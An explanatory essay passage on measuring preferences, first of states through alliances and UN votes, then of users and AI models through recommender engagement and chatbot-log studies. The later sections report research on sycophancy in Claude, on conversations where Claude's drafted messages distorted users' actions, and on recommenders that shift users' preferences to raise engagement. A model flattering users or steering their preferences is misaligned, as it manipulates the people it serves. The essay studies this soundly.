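Britain and China get the higher S because neither has an alliance with most countries. The United States' many other allies lower its score with Britain. With kappa, Britain's actual scores with France and the United States stayed positive, while those with China and the Soviet Union were negative for most of the Cold War.

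Häge also considers Scott's pi, which assumes that both states have the same underlying tendency to form ties and estimates it by averaging their rates. For X and Y, the average is 35% and pi is −0.10. He recommends kappa for alliances, because they require resources and a small country may have few alliances because it lacks the means. He recommends pi for UN votes, because voting yes takes no more resources than voting no. If one state votes yes more often than another, that probably reflects a real difference of opinion, which kappa would partly adjust for.

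Kappa can mislead too, because a state with almost no allies scores near zero with every other state, whatever its interests are. Häge accepts that no formula is simply correct and that the main test is whether the scores look plausible, although he calls plausibility "an especially shaky standard". If a researcher chooses kappa because it puts Britain close to the United States, she can't use it as independent evidence that they were close.

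Researchers are still proposing alternatives. The online collection *Downloadable Dyadic Foreign Policy Similarity Data Sets* includes an alignment index that Benati and Capurri introduced in 2026, which it describes as basically S with a correction for chance. The collection has scores based on alliances from 1816 to 2018 and on UN votes from 1946 to 2022.

The choice of formula can change a study's conclusions. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that economic development, open capital markets and compatible interests, rather than democracy itself, explain why democracies rarely fight each other. He left similarity of interests out of his analysis of wars, reporting that it made no significant difference. When Häge put S back in, calculated from UN votes, its effect was significant but the opposite of what was expected: pairs of states with more similar votes were more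 likely to go to war. One of the measures of democracy also became significant, contrary to Gartzke's argument.

Replacing S with kappa or pi restored Gartzke's results for democracy and the economy. But neither score had a significant effect on war, and the estimate for kappa was almost zero, so the results are not evidence that shared interests prevent war. Either shared interests matter less for war than the theory implies, or UN votes poorly measure the interests that states fight over.

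### Why states sign alliances

A better formula can't help if alliance commitments don't reflect shared interests. According to *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, only about 35% of the alliances in a standard data set include a promise of defence, while 56% include a promise not to attack each other. States often make that second promise because they distrust each other. Italy joined Austria-Hungary and Germany in the Triple Alliance of 1882 although relations between Italy and Austria-Hungary were not friendly.

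Other alliances are close to diplomatic routine. Russia, which has signed far more than any other state, agreed a non-aggression pledge with Belize in 2018, but the United States and Israel had no alliance of any form in the data as of 1991. The usual scale from 0 to 3 is also hard to defend, because it scores neutrality and non-aggression pacts both as 2, even though a neutrality pact concerns a war with a third country and a non-aggression pact often concerns a quarrel between the signatories. For these reasons the essay advises recording only whether an alliance exists, and using alliances mainly for the years before 1946, when there were no UN votes.

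### Estimating positions from UN votes

The advantage of UN General Assembly votes is that every member faces the same resolutions and can vote yes, no or abstain. Their weakness is that the agenda affects how much states appear to agree. Two states that agree about trade but not about the Middle East will seem to move apart in a year with more resolutions on the Middle East, although neither has changed its position.

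Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, address this by estimating an ideal point for each state in each year. An ideal point is a position on a line, and they interpret this line as running from opposition to support for the liberal international order led by the United States. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gives the central equation of a model adapted from theirs:

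*Z* = *βθ* + noise

The model resembles the one that Lewis and Tausanovitch tested on citizens and legislators. Here *θ* is the state's position that year, and *Z* is its inclination to support a resolution. The size of *β* again shows how sharply the resolution divides states, and its sign shows which side supports it. Because states can also abstain, each resolution has two cutpoints. A state votes yes if *Z* is above the higher one, votes no if *Z* is below the lower one, and abstains if *Z* is between them.

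For example, let *β* be −1 and the cutpoints 0.5 and −0.5, with noise that follows a standard normal distribution:

| State's position | No | Abstain | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| −1 | 7% | 24% | 69% |

A state's vote on this resolution is good evidence of its position. If *β* were 0, all three states would have the same chance of voting yes, and their votes would not be evidence of their positions. Unlike S, the model therefore gives little weight to agreement on resolutions that don't divide states along the line.

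The model described so far doesn't link one year to the next. If every state seems to vote more like the United States this year, all of them may have changed position, or the resolutions may have become easier for them to support. To tell these apart, Bailey and colleagues use resolutions that recur in nearly the same words across sessions. They hold *β* and the cutpoints fixed for each repeated resolution, so a change in a state's votes on these resolutions shows up as a change in its estimated position. If the state votes as before on the repeated resolutions and its agreement with others changes only because of new ones, its estimated position should stay roughly where it was. The model also assumes that positions usually change gradually, so one odd vote doesn't move a state's estimated position far.

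This solution assumes that each repeated text means the same thing every time. A government that has supported a call for peace talks for ten years may start to oppose it once talks are under way, even though its preferences have not changed. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, consider the solution's assumptions very strong and note that similar assumptions failed Lewis and Tausanovitch's tests.

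They also doubt that one dimension is enough. Two governments could have the same ideal point even if one objects to the liberal order's economic rules and the other to its stance on human rights. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) looked for a second dimension, since earlier models of this kind had allowed only one. S doesn't require the researcher to choose the number of dimensions, but it treats every resolution as equally informative.

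Chupilkin's own study shows how much the results of the two approaches can differ. He gave four language models the texts of 5,555 resolutions and asked them to vote on the content without representing any country. GPT-5 supported 97% of them. For the years since 2001, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to China among the five permanent members of the Security Council when measured by S, but closest to Russia when measured by ideal points. China votes for most resolutions that pass, as these models did, which is enough to produce a high S. On the resolutions that most clearly separate states, the models' votes were more like Russia's. By both measures, these three models were furthest from the United States.

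The study included only resolutions that the Assembly adopted, so a voter inclined to vote yes on anything would look much like the majority. GPT-5's closest match by S was Timor-Leste.

### Decisions without a vote

The Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. The chair asks whether anyone wants one, and if nobody does, the resolution passes by consensus. Häge and Hug found that between about 10% and almost 50% of resolutions went to a recorded vote, depending on the year. Studies that use only recorded votes therefore leave out at least half of the decisions.

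Häge and Hug show the effect with invented data for the United States and the Soviet Union. In each of two years there are ten resolutions, and the two states vote in exactly the same way in both years. The only change is that other states join them in supporting four resolutions in the second year, up from two in the first, so that more pass by consensus:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
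| Adopted by consensus | 2 | 4 |
| S, all decisions | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| S, recorded votes only | 0 | −0.33 |
| Kappa, all decisions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Kappa, recorded votes only | −0.07 | −0.33 |

When only recorded votes are counted, the superpowers appear to grow further apart because third countries have become more agreeable. Correcting for chance does not remove this problem. Absences also distort the record. In Häge and Hug's data, about 89% of the pairwise scores omit at least one resolution because one of the two states was absent.

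Häge and Hug count a consensus as a yes from every member. Consensus decisions can be important. In 1988 the US State Department included three in its list of the Assembly's most important decisions, one of them about the war in Afghanistan. A serious objection is that a state may keep quiet about a resolution it dislikes. Häge and Hug reply that states also vote yes to resolutions they dislike, so anyone who assumes that recorded votes show what states prefer should assume the same of consensus. The reply is fair, but it supports distrusting recorded votes as much as it supports trusting consensus.

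### Votes that do not express interests

A government may vote strategically, like the firm that requests a tariff in Frieden's example. Häge and Hug list several reasons for a government to support a resolution it dislikes: pressure from its peers, threats or promises from a powerful state, a bargain to trade votes on different subjects, or the wish to avoid looking like the loser at home. Any of these can make governments vote alike when they have no shared interest.

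Suppose a small state agrees with a donor on 50 of 100 resolutions and, in return for aid, also votes with the donor on 20 of the other 50. If nobody abstains, S rises from 0 to 0.4, and if both states vote yes half the time, so does kappa. An ideal-point model would also tend to place the small state too close to the donor. If the donor later cut off the aid and the state went back to voting as it liked, the model's estimates would show a change of preference. Repeated resolutions help to separate a change of preference from a change of agenda, but they can't separate it from a change of pressure, because either one can lead a state to change its votes on identical texts.

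States may also adjust to each other without any bribe. *A Network Approach to Geopolitics* (Liu, Redding and colleagues, 2026) models governments that weigh their domestic interests against the benefits of acting like the countries they are connected to, and that can pay to influence one another. For example, on a policy scale from 0 to 10, one government might choose 2 and its neighbour 8 if each acted alone. If both give equal weight to their own interest and to matching the other, they settle on 4 and 6. Their interests are 6 points apart, but an observer sees a gap of only 2. To infer the interests, the observer would need to know how much each government cares about matching the other, which the two actions don't reveal.

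Researchers have looked for signs of such bargains in foreign aid. Alesina and Dollar reported in 2000 that countries that voted with the United States more often received more American aid. Häge and Hug reproduced that result with the original measure, the share of votes in common, and then tried four others. S didn't significantly predict aid, with or without consensus decisions, and kappa did so only when they included consensus decisions. Häge and Hug conclude that there is very little evidence that UN votes affect aid. Even a firm correlation could mean either that a donor was paying for votes or that it was helping governments that already agreed with it. The votes would give a false impression of shared preferences only in the first case.

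Two states can also vote alike for different reasons, even when neither is under pressure. In 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution against an arms race in outer space by 128 votes to 50. It called for the peaceful use of space, but it also welcomed a draft treaty from China and Russia. A government could vote yes because it wanted space used peacefully or because it wanted to help China and Russia. All four of Chupilkin's language models voted yes, and the United States voted no. He attributes such differences partly to models responding to widely shared principles in a text, while governments vote strategically on the whole package. He notes that the models' votes are not evidence that they share China's or Russia's reasons.

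Speeches are another source of evidence. Bailey, Lee and Voeten's *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches* uses them because the Security Council holds few contested votes. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026) uses American speeches to measure the country's stance towards other countries, and checks the results against similarity in UN votes. A match between the two suggests that neither measure is mostly noise, but it is weaker evidence that they reflect sincere preferences, since a government that votes with an ally to please it has the same motive to praise it in a speech.

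### Rivals that vote alike

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, yet their ideal points have grown closer because they vote similarly on postcolonial issues. Fan (2025), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, compares ideal points with a score based on events between two countries, such as treaties, sanctions and attacks. A language model found the events and rated each from −10 for extreme conflict to 10 for extreme cooperation. The score runs from −1 to 1 and gives older events less weight. For India and Pakistan, it fell to −0.30 in the war of 1971, recovered to 0.40 later in the decade, and fell sharply again after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Greece and Turkey also continued to vote similarly after Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, although their relations deteriorated sharply.

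The votes may be good evidence of what India and Pakistan think about colonialism, but they are poor evidence about Kashmir, where the two conflict because both want the same territory. No formula for comparing votes can show a conflict over something the votes don't cover.

Fan's score has the opposite limitation, because it measures how two states treat each other. For the United States and Russia in 2022, five of the six events count as conflict, but an exchange of prisoners scores 7. The two governments could make that deal because they wanted different things: each wanted its own citizen back. In checks on a sample of cases, the model's yearly scores correlated at 0.80 with those of human coders, about as well as the coders' scores correlated with each other (0.76). This is evidence that the scores track relations between states, but not that they measure shared preferences.

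*Conceptualizing and Measuring Geopolitical Alignments* (2026), a review by Erik Voeten, classifies existing measures in two ways. The first is whether a measure concerns ideological disputes over the global order or a particular issue such as a border. The second is whether it treats alignment as agreement, as with similar UN votes, or as a relationship, as with alliances or arms sales. Saudi Arabia appears aligned with China on measures of ideology but with the United States on measures of security ties. Voeten also proposes a new indicator based on the ideological profiles of the countries that supply a state's weapons.

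Saudi Arabia's two results need not conflict. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Alliances in a Shifting Global Order*, the Saudi government maintains that its economic turn towards Asia is fully compatible with its security alliance with the United States, and it knows that China is unlikely to replace the United States as its protector in the foreseeable future. A government can dislike the American-led order and still prefer American protection to any available alternative. An investigator should therefore use past votes to predict how it would vote on a human rights resolution and security ties to predict whom it would ask for help if attacked.

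## What use of deployed systems shows about users' and models' preferences

Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots record far more choices than any assembly of governments makes. These records avoid hypothetical bias because people spend real time on what they read and watch. But the system also determines what people can choose from, and it may change what they want over time.

### Engagement as a proxy

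A recommender system decides which posts, videos or products to show each user. It has no direct measure of how much anyone values a post, so its designers use engagement as a proxy. On X, formerly Twitter, this includes following accounts, reading, reposting and replying, as Stanford (2026) reports. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe the version that Twitter used in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether the user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. A system of this kind then combines its predictions into a score:

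score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The weights a feed gives to different predicted actions strongly affect its ranking. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X counts a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Nina will like a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance that she will reply to a stranger's rant. If a like counts 1 and a reply 27, the photo scores 0.10 and the rant 0.27, so the rant ranks higher in her feed, even though she would reply only to disagree with it.

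### Two selves and one record

Even an action that seems to show enjoyment can mislead an observer about what a person wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl when the guest is hoping the host will take it away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post. The post appeals to it with probability *p*, in which case the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Each post is worth *v* on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and after each post it wants more with probability *q*. Reading a post also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have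 done with the time.

A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self enjoys an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts, gaining *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each of these costs *W* and brings nothing. So for a user who visits the platform,

satisfaction = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

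Say a post is worth 1.5 to Omar and costs him 1 in time, and *q* is 0.9, so that he wants ten posts on average:

| Chance that a post appeals to his impulsive self | Average session | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 posts | 5 |
| 50% | 11 posts | 4 |
| 75% | 13 posts | 2 |
| 80% | 14 posts | 1 |
| 90% | 0 posts | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave Omar worse off by 4 on average. His reflective self foresees this and stays away. If a platform made its posts gradually harder to put down, his sessions would lengthen until he suddenly quit.

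The platform could also have lengthened his sessions by making posts that hold his reflective self's interest for longer. If he wanted 13 posts and his impulsive self played no part, his satisfaction would be 6.5. An average session of 13 posts is consistent with a satisfaction of either 6.5 or 2, so session lengths alone can't show which is right.

Posts that appeal to the impulsive self may also be more valuable, so they aren't always bad for the user. If *v* were 1.5 + 0.4*p*, Omar's satisfaction would rise from 5 to 6 as *p* went from 0 to 50%, and fall as *p* rose further.

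Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform sincerely wants to please its users, so the problem in their model comes from treating behaviour as preference, not from greed. They stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which avoids the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. No record of scrolling could establish this assumption, but a platform that accepts it can learn more about those preferences by collecting other data, for example by asking users what they want to see.

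### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users recruited through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

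Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. An investigator who relied on time spent would conclude that the algorithm served users better, even though users' own ratings showed hardly any benefit overall and some harm on politics.

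The tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side. People might read such tweets on impulse and regret it, as in the Kleinberg model, or they might enjoy them but be reluctant to admit it, which would be social desirability bias. The audit can't fully separate these explanations, though participants did report feeling angrier and worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets.

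The researchers next simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. Such a feed necessarily matches people's answers better. It was also less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

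Many tweets had tied scores, and the researchers first broke these ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility to the other side, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. Favouring these tweets adds the researchers' own goal to what users said they wanted. The pool of tweets was also very limited, since half of it came from the algorithm. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

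People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so even the chronological feed does not reflect what they would have chosen without the algorithm. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the feeds of 715 American users of X and had a language model label the values in each post, such as tradition or caring. They calculated rank correlations between the values in the posts and those each user claimed to hold. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the user followed, and −0.15 for the values that made a post more likely to appear in the algorithm's feed. So people had chosen to follow accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that fitted those values less well.

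The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Replies may be part of the reason. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated positively with their own values, but for posts that Democrats replied to, the correlation was −0.07. If users reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm will learn to show them more such posts. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the evidence on engagement comes from only 961 actions by 149 people.

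### Values in conversations with Claude

A chatbot's logs also contain its replies, so researchers can look for signs of both parties' values. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than facts alone. Another copy of Claude then labelled the values in each conversation. It counted any consideration that Claude's replies stated or implied. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". To protect privacy, it labelled users' values only when they stated them outright.

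The analysis produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values. The most common were helpfulness (23% of conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. Claude supported the user's values in 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5%. About a third of conversations contained no user values to respond to, and excluding these raises the figures to 66% and 8%. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users seemed to want harmful or unethical content.

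Huang and colleagues also measured mirroring, where the same label appeared for both the user and Claude. Among conversations in which the user expressed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of those where Claude was supportive, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's concerns, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted.

Mirroring is weak evidence that Claude and the user want the same things. Suppose Nina asks for help writing a blunt letter and Omar asks for help writing a tactful one. Claude could mirror both of them, but it can't share both their preferences about how to write letters. It may just be doing what each of them asked. Huang and colleagues also raise the possibility of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

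Some mirroring would also happen by chance, especially of values that Claude expresses often, such as professionalism. The study used a stricter procedure for users than for Claude, and a model from the same family as Claude did the labelling, which could bias the labels towards helpfulness.

A more basic problem is that these labels don't record comparisons, and a preference is a comparison. Two friends may both value honesty and kindness but disagree about whether to tell a third friend that his novel is dull. To find out whether Claude agreed with a user, a researcher would need conversations where two values conflict and Claude's choice between them doesn't just follow the user's lead.

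Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, partly addresses this. It covers 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages, and reduces the thousands of labels to four scales, such as one from warmth to rigour. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so mirroring of the user should explain less of the result. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference to the user, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and more often challenged users' assumptions. These differences were small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation from the average. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four scales captured only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, and the labels were assigned by Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study.

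Claude's responses also varied by language: they were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. If a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker want equally frank comments on the same business plan, Claude will probably suit one of them better than the other. The study shows how the models differ from each other, but it doesn't measure how well any of them matches its users, because Anthropic did not ask users what they wanted.

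### Approval and later regret

Users' ratings have some of the same weaknesses as clicks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as a chat in which Claude writes every message a user sends to a romantic partner. Severe cases of even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

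In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many soon regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded the opposite judgement. These cases can't show how common regret is, because Sharma and colleagues could see it only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation. They also accept that some people may really want to leave decisions to an AI system.

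### When the system changes the user

So far the user's preferences have been a fixed target, even if a hard one to see. A system that people use every day may also move the target. Suppose a video app shows Nina some kinds of video more than others, and its order stays the same from January to June:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app, both months | Gossip | Sport | Cookery | Documentaries |
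| Nina in January | Documentaries | Cookery | Sport | Gossip |
| Nina in June | Gossip | Sport | Documentaries | Cookery |

Between January and June, the Kendall distance between Nina's preferences and the app's order falls from 6, the maximum, to 1. The whole drop comes from a change in Nina's preferences, because the app's June order is still at a distance of 6 from what she wanted in January. The scores alone could be mistaken for evidence that the app had learned her tastes.

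*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard model of sequential tasks to cover this. The person's reward function becomes *R*_θ, where *θ* stands for her current preferences, and the system's actions can change *θ*. The same step can then receive different scores before and after the change:

*R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ≠ *R*_θ′(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

Regret no longer has a single value, because it depends on which version of the person scores the outcome. The paper also shows that existing training methods may reward a system for influencing people in questionable ways.

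Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose scoring the same choices by several versions of a user's preferences. One is her preferences at the start. Another is the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which stands in for how her tastes would have changed without the system's influence. They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew:

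| Recommender trained to maximise | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term total of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender looks best if we check only whether users like what they now get. But it achieved this by shifting users' preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy, and its choices had no value when judged by their original preferences. The third recommender had somewhat lower engagement but did much better on the other two scores.

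Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing people's preferences, so it shows only that this can happen. With real users, the investigator would have to infer preferences from choices, which requires assumptions. Staying close to someone's initial preferences isn't always good, since preferences also change as people learn and grow up.

Experiments on real people have so far found little lasting change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that altering YouTube recommendations changed what people watched but barely affected their political attitudes. The experiments did not test long-term exposure. They also measured political attitudes, and a system could change someone's taste in videos without changing their politics.

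Talking with a chatbot can briefly shift the values people express. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The model's instructions named no values and barred it from recommending a decision. The other participants read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. Right afterwards, those who had chatted put more weight on personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones than those who had read the text. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. A researcher who compares a chatbot's values with its user's should therefore not rely on a questionnaire that the user fills in straight after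 a chat.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that researchers should follow people's preferences over time, from passing wants to lasting values, and ask whether people endorse the changes on reflection. They have not tested this on data, and they note that measuring a preference can change it. A randomised trial could address part of this problem. Researchers would give some people the system and others a random or chronological feed, and question both groups at the start, at the end and some months later. Within each group, some people could skip the first questionnaire. If their later answers differed from those of the rest of their group, the first questionnaire would probably have changed what people said they wanted.
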